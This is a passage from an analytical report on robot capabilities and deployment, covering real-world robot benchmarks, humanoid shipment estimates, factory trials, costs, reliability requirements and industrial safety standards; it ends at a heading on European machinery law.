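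In the tests without teaching, evaluators visited 124 sites over 41 days, including homes, offices, libraries, parks, food courts and factories. They made up tasks from whatever was at hand. Two models attempted each task in turn, and the evaluator did not know which was which. Across 5,699 comparisons, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories of task, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, or handling cloth. The models succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10, where the robots made almost no progress towards the goal.

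Testing at many sites takes more work than testing in one laboratory, but it probably gives more accurate results. RoboArena, an earlier network of seven academic institutions, made 612 comparisons with a single type of arm. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its rankings were closer to those from exhaustive testing than ordinary single-site rankings were. RoboColosseum has a possible conflict of interest, because several of its authors also helped build MolmoAct2, which did best of the five robot models on the untaught tasks. Hiding the models' identities from the evaluators reduces that concern.

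Physical Intelligence's own results for new tasks are much better. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sets of three to six instructions, and found that it followed most of them.

Part of the difference may come from improvement in the models, since RoboColosseum used π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released a year before π0.7. The company also chose its own tasks and robots, while Nguyen's evaluators could request any task that looked feasible. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data is so large that they cannot be sure which tasks are new to the model. Testing π0.7 on tasks chosen by outside evaluators would show how much of its advantage remains.

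Some evidence suggests that robots are improving steadily on a fixed set of tasks. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), a test on real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 43.7% of attempts, compared with 28.3% for π0, a model from about six months earlier. But when a single version of π0.5 had to handle several tasks, its success rate fell to 17.7%. The versions trained separately for each task put shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts, but they plugged in a network cable in only 20% and never finished making a sandwich.

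When Physical Intelligence announced *π0.5* in 2025, it described generalization as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. Generalization here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The RoboColosseum results fit that view, because models that did well after 100 demonstrations did badly without them. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five robot models on untaught tasks and first on taught ones. However, the two sets of tasks differed, so the gap between the scores does not measure generalization alone.

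Speed is harder to judge. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for closing a laptop and 90 for taking a bowl out of a microwave, but a time limit shows only the slowest acceptable pace. Ai and colleagues counted successes per hour and found π0.7 faster than the company's specialist models at folding laundry and building boxes, but that doesn't show how it compares with a person. A robot can be useful even if it is slower than a person. If it worked all 168 hours of the week at a quarter of a person's speed, it could match the output of someone who works 40 hours, unless the rest of a production line had to wait for it.

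### Body or controller

When a robot drops a plate, the fault could lie in its body or its control software. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, helps to identify which. If the person can do the task with the same robot, the body is good enough and the software is the limit.

In RoboColosseum, operators wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a humanoid with simple two-fingered grippers. They recorded 100 good demonstrations each of putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. The five models then attempted these tasks 625 times on the same type of robot and never succeeded. On average they got between 13% and 23% of the way. The demonstrations show that the robot's body could do all five tasks under human control.

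Successful recordings do not show how reliable the robot's body is, though. If an operator needed three attempts for every good recording, the success rate would be only a third. That would still be far better than the models' rate, but the robot would need better hardware as well as better software before anyone could rely on it.

Ai and colleagues compared people and π0.7 more directly. They asked ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, to fold shirts using a pair of industrial arms. The operators had never folded shirts with these arms, and π0.7 had not been trained on recordings of anyone folding laundry with them. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The operators scored 90.9% on partial progress, compared with 85.6% for the model.

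In this case, the model controlled the robot about as well as a skilled person on a first attempt. The remaining failures might be due to the arms, which Ai and colleagues found harder to steer and less suited to precise grasps than the lighter arms used for most of the training. Or the operators might have needed more practice. Retesting them after a week of folding would help show how well the robot's hardware can perform.

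These results support much of Binder's case that hardware is not the bottleneck. Besides remotely operated machines, he points to industrial arms, which have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could not see or think. He also points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than these hooks, so he concludes that the hands would be good enough with a capable mind in control. Denain and Rivière likewise observe that better software has often made up for limited robot hardware.

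The comparison with prostheses is less convincing than the tests, because a person with a hook still feels the load through the arm and shoulder and may have a natural hand to help. A successful weld or a folded towel also doesn't show that a robot hand can survive millions of movements in a dusty factory. Musk has named the hands as one of the main problems with Optimus, which suggests a durable and dexterous hand is still hard to build. Binder's argument is therefore stronger on the range of tasks robots can do than on how long they can keep doing them.

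If control is the main limit, robots' abilities could improve suddenly. A factory that wanted stronger arms would have to buy new ones, but it could run a better model on the machines it already has. Demand might then jump before makers of reducers and other parts had time to prepare, much as in Denain and Rivière's scenario.

### Touch and video

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more doubtful. He argues that dexterity requires touch sensing and that robots can't learn dexterity from video because video doesn't record touch. A video of a mechanic tightening a bolt, for example, shows how far her hand turns but not the rising resistance she feels, which is how she knows when to stop.

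Robots can already do a variety of manual tasks without touch sensors. π0.7 works from camera images and joint positions, using grippers with two flat jaws. Ai and colleagues report that it makes espresso, folds laundry, peels vegetables and slices courgettes. The humanoid's operators also had little or no sense of how hard its grippers were pressing, but could use it to hang up keys and fold towels.

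The operators' success suggests that robots can do these tasks without touch sensors, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn them without touch data. The operators had handled keys and cloth all their lives and knew how they slip, catch and bend. A model trained only on videos lacks this experience and may have to get it from robots' own attempts.

A sense of touch might have prevented some of the failures in these tests. On the Franka arm, MolmoAct2 got the laptop at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. π0.5 got it at least nearly closed every time and closed it fully in 17. A camera may miss a thin gap under the lid, but a finger would feel the lid stop. People also rely on touch to plug in a network cable, which π0.5 managed only 20% of the time. But the models could have failed for other reasons, such as stopping too early or misjudging the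 angle.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) presents robot models that use information about physical contact instead of a written instruction. They outperformed π0.5 in new places and with new objects, which suggests that contact information is useful and that language describes it poorly. However, knowing where a gripper should touch an object is different from feeling how hard it presses, so the result supports Brooks only indirectly.

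Most of the evidence on the data half of the argument comes from companies. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a robot model whose initial training used more than a million hours of first-person video, or roughly 170 years of waking life. The company claims to have found a scaling law, meaning that performance improves predictably with more video. It made the claim in a press release, and independent testers would need to confirm it. Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that larger robot models are better at learning from videos of people.

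If these claims hold up, video could teach robots much of what they need, such as which objects go together and in what order to do things, but still leave them poor at tasks that depend on force. Brooks's argument already looks too strong for laundry and kitchen work, where small errors rarely matter. It remains plausible for pressing a bearing onto a shaft or starting a screw in its thread, where parts fit tightly and the moment they engage is often hidden from view. Running the same model on the same robot with and without touch sensors would test his argument directly.

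### General AI models as robot controllers

Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how physical objects behave.

RoboColosseum tested an early form of this idea by letting three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, control robots. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot models, the general models got further with the task 394 times, the specialised models got further 265 times, and 242 were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

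General ability carries over to robots, at least enough for general models to compete with models made for robots. But the general models also had success rates of 13% or less in every category, so getting further with a task often meant failing at a later step. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies now largely leave coding to AI. The same generation of AI cannot reliably tidy an unfamiliar table.

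This is consistent with Binder's view that current systems are not close to AGI. But AI's progress in office work is an unreliable guide to when capable robots will arrive, because AI could do most office jobs for years before it could control a robot well. Both abilities could also arrive close together if the general models' lead over robot models keeps growing, but one round of tests cannot show whether it is growing.

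General knowledge may help more with planning than with movement. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from its robot data, it could not work out the whole procedure. It could, however, follow a person's short instructions, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train a planning model, without recording any new movements, and the model guided the robot about as well as the person had.

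Generated images can also guide a robot. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data showed only the reverse. It needed an image-generating model, trained partly on material from the web, to draw what the scene should look like a few moments later. A general AI model could guide many robots in this way before it becomes capable of controlling their fingers. In a factory, it might indicate which valve a robot should open next while a specialised model controlled the turning.

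### Industrial tasks that tests hardly touch

These benchmarks mostly use household objects, and hardly any of the tasks resemble work in mining, construction, machining or assembly. The evaluators visited some factories, but two of the robots they used were small arms on trolleys, which cannot lift a beam or reach into a crusher. The table pairs examples of industrial work with the nearest task in the tests.

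| Industry | Examples of necessary work | Nearest test task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Replacing a conveyor roller, clearing a blocked crusher | None | Unknown |
| Construction | Pulling cable through a wall, fitting overhead pipe | Carrying a box with a humanoid | 0% |
| Machining | Clamping an uneven casting, changing a worn cutter | Putting a marker in a pen holder | 0–88% |
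| Assembly | Connecting a wiring harness, fitting a gear to a shaft | Plugging in a network cable | 20% at best |

Even the test tasks that resemble industrial jobs do so only loosely. A marker can sit anywhere in its holder, but a badly clamped casting may come loose and break the machine. The test tasks are also much shorter. π0.7 took up to five minutes on the new kitchen tasks, and Physical Intelligence says its memory system handles tasks of more than ten minutes, but wiring a substation takes a crew many days.

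Factory work, unlike housework, often repeats the same task thousands of times in the same place. A company can teach a robot on the spot, so the results for taught tasks are the better guide to what robots can do in factories. Teaching need not take long. If a factory had 1,000 different tasks and each demonstration took two minutes, recording 100 demonstrations of every task would take about 3,300 hours, less than two years of work for one person. Training on the recordings still requires computing power and complicated data processing, as Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains. In October 2026 the company began offering to handle the training and data processing for its customers. A rival, Generalist, opened a waiting list for its own models on the same day, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

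Repair and construction are more like the untaught tasks, because a conveyor can jam in hundreds of ways and a building site changes every day. If the test results carry over, robots will take on repetitive work at fixed stations first, while people continue to do most repairs, machine installation and building. An industrial explosion requires both more output from existing factories and more factories, and robots would increase output from existing factories sooner.

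Videos of robots at work are even weaker evidence of coverage than benchmarks are. A short video shows that a robot did something once, but not how many attempts the company made, whether a person helped or how the robot would cope with a different object. The video may also be sped up. Physical Intelligence, for example, labels a video of one customer's robots as playing at twice normal speed.

Even careful tests are too small to establish the reliability that factories need. On the Franka arm, π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in all 25 attempts. A robot that fails 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To be equally confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Small failure rates also add up over a longer job. A robot that completes each step 94% of the time will get through ten steps without a mistake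 only about 54% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

Some failures do more harm than leaving a task unfinished. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing GR00T N1.7 on the microwave after nine attempts and LingBot-VLA v2 on one of the drawers after one attempt, because continuing was unsafe. A robot with the same faults at a lathe or a high-voltage switchboard could halt production for days or injure someone, so an employer would have reason to keep it away from such equipment even if it succeeded most of the time.

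## What robots in paid work do now

Employers who pay for a robot bear the consequences when it fails, so purchases and hours worked are a different kind of evidence from laboratory scores. Factories ran about five million conventional industrial robots in 2025. Estimates of humanoid robot sales that year range from 7,000 to 18,000, and many of those machines went to laboratories.

### Counting humanoids

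The lowest count for 2025 is about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional service use, a figure from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The IFR defines a humanoid as a robot that looks like a person and works autonomously in a place designed for people, with or without legs. The count excludes consumer and military humanoids. It may also miss some sales, because it relies on reports from suppliers and national associations, and the IFR has to invite makers to join its survey.

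Research firms report higher totals. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports that the firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts 16,000 robots that customers installed. The highest total, about 18,000 robots shipped, comes from the market researcher IDC and appears in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. According to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, a Chinese report from March 2026 put China's total at 14,400 robots, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide.

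| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | Installations |
| Epoch AI | about 16,000 | Production |
| Chinese report of March 2026 | about 17,000 | Shipments, worked out from China's share |
| IDC | about 18,000 | Shipments |

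Even a single company's output depends on what one counts. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215, according to 廖's report on its prospectus. OODA Loop's *Chinese firms outpace US rivals in 2025 humanoid robot shipments* reports that Omdia credited Unitree with only 4,200 shipments and put the Shanghai company AgiBot first with 5,168. Unitree's sales and AgiBot's shipments add up to about 10,400, well above the IFR's worldwide total. So the IFR must have left out many of these two makers' robots, perhaps because consumers bought them, because they did not work autonomously or because nobody reported them.

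The counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. In *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, Yu (2026) gives a total of just over 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry group announced more than 40,000 from China alone, which he said was 97% of the world total. 廖 warns against comparing this last figure with the March report's figure for 2025, because neither report disclosed how its compilers counted shipments.

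AgiBot's production offers a rough check on these counts. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the company's total output rose from 5,000 robots to 15,000 in the six months to June. If AgiBot shipped all of the 10,000 robots it added and kept the 38% share that Omdia gave it for 2025, the whole industry shipped about 26,000 in that half-year, which is close to the lower count. If the higher count is right, AgiBot's share fell to about a quarter, which is possible because dozens of companies have entered the market. In either case, makers shipped more humanoids in six months than any of these counts gives for all of 2025.

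### The buyers

Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies bought others to generate data for improving AI models. Carmakers are among the most important early customers, but she said they were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

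IDC's broader list of uses, as reported by Jiemian, covers entertainment, scientific research, data collection, guided services such as showing visitors around, manufacturing and warehousing. The Shenzhen company UBTECH sold 1,079 units in its full-size humanoid business in 2025, and 廖 reports similarly varied orders from carmakers, other manufacturers, logistics firms and centres that collect data for robot AI.

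Robots bought for data collection could help widen the range of tasks robots can do later, but these purchases don't show that today's robots do enough useful work to justify their price. The purchases also depend on investors. Fortune (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that funding for humanoid companies grew from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025. If that funding ended, demand for research and data robots would probably fall regardless of factory demand.

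Investors show some signs of caution. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid robot companies.

### At work in three companies

The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure tested its humanoids. According to Figure, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), the robots worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped to build more than 30,000 cars.

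Those totals amount to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, a respectable pace for a production task. But the robots worked only about 26 hours a week combined, while a person on a 40-hour week would have worked about 1,900 hours over the same 11 months. They also handled only three parts per car. The trial is therefore good evidence that a humanoid can do one repetitive job for months, though only weak evidence that it can staff a car plant. The totals don't show how often a person had to step in. BMW was satisfied enough to say it would deploy the next model, Figure 03.

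AgiBot ran a shorter, more intensive trial from 23 to 28 June 2026, when eight of its robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang. They loaded, unloaded and moved products. China Daily repeats the company's claims that they placed items to within a millimetre and told good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate.

Eight robots working for six full days would log 1,152 hours, nearly as many as Figure's robots logged in 11 months. But six days is too short to measure durability. If each robot broke down once a month on average, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of the eight broke down during the run. The 100% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many faulty tablets came down the line. An AgiBot executive said the robots were now doing real production work, although the newspaper describes the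 run as "prototype validation".

The line's setup time may matter more than either accuracy claim. AgiBot says the first workstation took about four months to go live and each later copy took one to two weeks. If that holds for other products, a factory could spread the work of teaching one job over many stations. Faster setup of copies would help much less with jobs that exist only once in each plant, including a lot of maintenance work.

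Amazon and the logistics company GXO use Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, to pick cases and unload trailers, according to IBTimes Australia, which calls it the first commercially deployed humanoid. Toyota tested three Digits for a year at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, where they loaded plastic boxes onto automated vehicles. It then signed a contract to rent four more, according to the website Live in the Future.

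A repeat order after a year of use is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because by then the customer knows how often the machine fails. But seven robots on one loading job do a very small share of the work in a large car plant. As in that job, the robots loading parts at BMW and moving tablets at Longcheer pick up a known object and put it in a known place. None of the trials involved the repair, wiring or machine installation that industrial growth would also require.

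### How people help

Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, writes that some developers still rely heavily on teleoperation, which needs one operator per robot. This saves no labour, so it makes sense only if the operator is cheaper than the worker the robot replaces, or if the robot works somewhere people can't. Edwards prefers to have one person supervise 50 or more robots and step in only when something unusual happens. He has a stake in the comparison, because he is a founder of Plus One Robotics, which built its business on that kind of supervision.

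His ratio requires the robots to be very reliable. If each request for help takes the supervisor two minutes, one person can handle at most 30 requests an hour. With 50 robots, each can ask for help only once every 100 minutes on average. A robot that picks 1,000 parcels an hour would handle about 1,670 in that time, so it would have to succeed unaided in at least 99.94% of its picks. The success rate would have to be higher still to keep robots from queuing for help.

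Edwards expects the need for human help to fall but never to reach zero. If industry always needed one human supervisor for every 50 robots, the number of people would eventually limit the number of robots. But ten million people could supervise 500 million robots, so this limit could slow the industrial explosion only after several doublings.

### Why factories want so many nines

According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids that compete with conventional automation have to match its cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. Factories also expect durable machines that perform consistently, because one failure can stop many other machines.

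Holm (2026), in *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 16,000 Units in 2025*, reports a best factory-trial success rate of 90.2% on a single task and says car assembly lines need 99%. Both figures are secondhand and only a rough guide. On a line that makes one car a minute, a robot would fail about every ten minutes at 90.2%, every 100 minutes at 99%, and about once a week at 99.99%.

A robot that completes each step of a 20-step repair 99% of the time will finish the repair without an error 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 98% of the time, and at Holm's 90.2%, 13% of the time.

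Uptime, the share of time that a machine is available to work, compounds along a production line. In a line of 100 stations with no stock of half-finished goods between them, any stoppage halts the whole line. If each station is available 99% of the time and they break down independently, the line runs only 37% of the time. With 99.99% uptime at each station, it runs 99% of the time. A single machine in continuous use would be stopped for 53 minutes a year at 99.99% uptime, compared with more than three and a half days at 99%.

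Real factories relax this requirement by keeping some stock between stations or a worker ready to take over. Errors matter even less in warehouses, where a dropped box usually delays only that box. This probably helps explain why humanoids have started with loading and carrying at the edges of production lines. A fully automated factory would have no worker nearby to take over, so its robots would have to be more reliable than those in today's trials, or able to recover from one another's mistakes.

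### Humanoids and specialised machines

Edwards thinks cost, more than intelligence, now keeps humanoids out of factories. He writes that one leading developer put the cost of its robot at several hundred thousand dollars. In parcel sorting, the best humanoids reach about 1,000 picks an hour in controlled demonstrations, while specialised machines reach 1,300 to nearly 3,000. A warehouse busy enough to run a humanoid on every shift could spend the same money on a specialised system that does more.

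His cost estimate is at the high end. Fortune reports that Bank of America puts the cost of producing a Western robot at the pilot stage at $90,000 to $100,000, and the cost of parts for a Chinese one at $35,000, falling below $17,000 by 2030. UBTECH took in about 820 million yuan from its 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or roughly 760,000 yuan (a little over $100,000) per robot. Unitree sells its small G1 for $13,500, according to IBTimes Australia, but a robot that cheap has fewer capabilities.

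The effect of price depends on how many hours the robot works. The table is based on a robot lifespan of three years and excludes the cost of repairs, electricity and supervision.

| Cost of the robot | Cost per hour, one shift (2,000 hours a year) | Cost per hour, around the clock (8,000 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $50 | $12.50 |
| $100,000 | $17 | $4.20 |
| $35,000 | $5.80 | $1.50 |

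A $300,000 humanoid working one shift costs roughly two to four times the $13 to $26 an hour that American labourers earn, even if it works as fast as they do. At $100,000, it would be competitive on one shift if it matched their speed, but not if it worked half as fast. The last row understates the cost because $35,000 covers only parts, but it shows that price could soon stop being an obstacle.

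This makes it hard to separate Edwards's cost problem from a lack of skill. A robot that could do ten different jobs would have work on every shift, so it would cost less per hour even at the same price. Edwards points out that makers could also cut the price if they sold more. Both savings depend on the robot being useful enough to attract more customers. His argument that the technology is mostly ready is strongest for parcel handling, his own field, and RoboColosseum's results on unfamiliar tasks weigh against extending it to the rest of industry. Trade policy could also keep prices high for American buyers, since the US communications regulator has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids.

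### The other five million robots

While humanoids remain in trials, conventional robots are selling in record numbers. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The number in use worldwide rose by 9% to about five million, a pace that would double it in eight years.

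Most robots in paid work are arms that stay in one place and repeat a single task. They weld and paint car bodies, stack boxes, load machine tools and test electronics. This works because each part arrives in the same place and orientation. A conventional arm needs little general skill, but engineers have to design the station around it, which is worthwhile only when the task will repeat many thousands of times.

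Non-humanoid mobile robots also far outnumber humanoids in warehouses. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Digit therefore has to compete with wheeled machines as well as with people.

Despite decades of investment, robots of every kind do only part of factory work. The world's manufacturers have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066, or one robot for every nine people. This ratio is only a rough measure of how much of the work robots do, because one arm may do the work of several people. But South Korean companies can afford robots and buy about 30,000 a year, and they still employ many people for jobs that fixed automation does not do.

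Robots already help make robots. Yaskawa, a Japanese manufacturer, uses its own arms to assemble others, and Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* mentions a UBTECH factory in which humanoids assemble humanoids. The important number would be the share of all the labour that robots do, including labour in the supply chain, because even when humanoids do assembly work, people still make the gears, maintain the plant and mine the ore.

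Better AI could spread through this established industry before humanoids become common. The IFR expects machine vision and easier programming to lower the cost of setting up ordinary robots and open new uses for them. But it forecasts only modest growth of about 7% a year, from 655,000 installations in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, so it evidently does not expect a sudden jump in what industrial robots can do this decade.

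### Targets and forecasts

American makers of humanoid robots have set targets far above their output, while Chinese makers are closer to their targets. Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to the chart publisher Voronoi, which used figures from the news site Rest of World.

| Maker | Humanoids shipped or sold in 2025 | Stated target or capacity |
|---|---|---|
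| Tesla | about 150 | 1 million a year |
| Figure | about 150 | 12,000 a year |
| Agility | about 150 | 10,000 a year |
| UBTECH | 1,079 | capacity for over 6,000 a year by the end of 2025 |
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026 |

Tesla has the most ambitious target. Live in the Future gives its goal as a million robots a year by late 2026, but the company began production at Fremont only in October 2026. Musk now hopes to reach about that rate by the end of 2027. To get there from 150 robots in 2025, Tesla would have to double its output about every two and a half months. Wartime American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. The comparison does not rule out Tesla's target, because production of a new product can grow very quickly from a small base, but Tesla has already missed its late-2026 date by at least a year.

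Boston Dynamics plans to make 30,000 robots a year. It had not deployed its Atlas humanoid on a large scale by September 2026 and was still losing money, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

Analysts, by contrast, have had to raise some of their forecasts. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. AgiBot alone hopes to ship nearly that many. Counterpoint Research forecast in January that customers would have installed more than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2027. If the Chinese industry group's count is right, the total could pass 100,000 around the end of 2026.

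Bank of America forecasts that makers will ship 90,000 robots worldwide in 2026. That would require shipping about 49,000 in the second half of the year on the higher count for the first half, or 68,000 on the lower one. The bank expects annual shipments to reach 1.2 million by 2030, doubling about every 13 months. That is slightly below the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a demand shock, so even an optimistic bank does not assume that robots will soon do most manual jobs.

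Shipment forecasts can come true without robots doing much more work, because they count robots in research laboratories as well as those on production lines. Counterpoint Research's forecast of where robots will be used is therefore more informative. It expects logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of installations in 2027. That forecast will be wrong if most buyers in 2027 are still laboratories, data centres and entertainers, even if total shipments match forecasts. Denain and Rivière have also published questions on the future of robotics with the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people who don't sell robots can forecast these trends.

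### The limit today and after a leap in skill

At the rate of the first half of 2026, makers would ship between 44,000 and 82,000 humanoids in a year. Current supplies of reducers, a type of precision gear, could support roughly 500,000, more than five times as many, so they do not limit the total today. AgiBot's rapid expansion is consistent with this. Its head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, told China Daily that the main bottleneck was finding commercially viable uses rather than manufacturing capacity. He may have wanted to defend his own department's record, but admitting a lack of profitable uses does not help a robot company. He also named chips as a serious difficulty.

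Task coverage, meaning the range of jobs robots can do at an acceptable cost, is therefore most likely what limits the number of useful humanoids. Permission seems less important so far, since BMW, Longcheer and Toyota all let humanoids into their plants and gave them simple loading jobs. If rules were the main obstacle, we would expect to see robots that had proved themselves on harder work but were still kept out of plants. Safety rules may still explain why some plants never ran a trial, which would not show up in shipment counts.

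Current sales don't show when robots will improve or how fast production would grow afterwards. If new software suddenly made existing humanoids capable of most factory jobs, it could upgrade at most about 60,000 machines from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and many of those would be too small or too worn for industrial work. Any other robots would have to be built, and the supply of reducers could then limit production.

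## How rules have affected robots and the sites they need

Shipment counts leave out the robots that rules kept out of factories, so comparing places that regulate the same machine differently helps to show the effect of rules. Some rules govern the machine itself, such as how it must behave when a person comes near. Others govern where it may work, such as whether a truck may drive itself on a public road. Others cover whether anyone may build the mine, factory or power plant.

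A rule can delay production or cap it. A year-long safety test delays each new robot model, but afterwards the maker can sell as many as it likes. An office that can approve only ten mines a year caps the number that can open, and this cap matters more the faster industry tries to grow.

### Robots behind a fence

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, and their makers and installers follow ISO 10218, a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the work cell that a company builds around it. ISO published new editions in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision brings in the requirements for collaborative robots, which share a space with people. Machine Design's *Warning!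 Explicit Content* describes much of the rest as clarification, since Part 2 now spells out safeguards that the 2011 edition only implied.

The simplest way to meet the standard is to keep people away from the robot. The installer puts it inside a fence, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Inside, the robot can move at full speed and does not need to recognise people. The fence does not limit how many robots a factory runs or how much of the work they do. Humanoids can work this way too, and Agility's already do, inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, as Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports.

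A fully automated factory could be one large fenced cell, so fencing would disrupt it little. Fencing is more disruptive while people still do some of the work. If repairers had to enter a cell for ten minutes every two hours, its robots would lose about 8% of their working time.

Better sensing can remove the need for a fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its small MR-1 arm, which moves at up to 10 metres a second, is the first fast industrial arm certified to work without one. It detects people nearby and adjusts its speed. The company's chief executive says safety, not intelligence, holds back AI robots, though the company sells safety technology and has a commercial interest in that claim. But if the certification works as the company describes, improving the robot was enough to lift the restriction, with no change in the rules.

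### Robots that have to balance

When something goes wrong with an ordinary arm, a safety circuit cuts the power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Mint reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). If a stiff, evenly weighted body of height L topples over, its top hits the floor at a speed of

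√(3gL),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, that is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

Makers are looking for ways to make humanoids fail more safely. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. If this manoeuvre depends on the motors, the robot needs backup power and electronics for it. Brandt writes in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that some workplaces may demand performance level e, the highest grade for safety controls, which requires redundant, closely monitored systems. He is chief technology officer at Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids, but the physical problem he describes is real.

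The grades matter more as the number of robots grows. At level d, a safety function may fail dangerously up to once in a million hours, and at level e up to once in ten million. If a million humanoids each had one such function and worked 8,000 hours a year, level d would allow up to 8,000 dangerous failures a year and level e up to 800. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because a failed safety function does harm only if someone needs it at that moment.

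Existing standards do not cover this hazard. According to ISO's original proposal, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, and ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of robots moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. In *ZDNet Korea's report on the ISO talks*, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

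Franklin says that standards are not law but become hard to avoid when customers or regulators ask for certification. Until 2028, a cautious factory owner can therefore keep humanoids behind a fence or wait. American industry has its own standard for industrial mobile robots, and ANSI, the US standards institute, lists a 2026 addition to it on the duties of companies that use them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology and that researchers give them less attention than physical safety.

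Even the finished standard will not cover some of the places where an industrial explosion would need robots. ISO says the draft does not cover the hazards of underground use, explosive atmospheres or handling molten metal. It applies only in workplaces closed to the public, and a separate Part 2 will cover fitting the robots into particular jobs. These exclusions don't ban humanoids from mines or steel mills, but the owner would have to make the safety case without the standard's help, and wheeled or tracked machines that can't fall over may be the easier choice.

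### European machinery law

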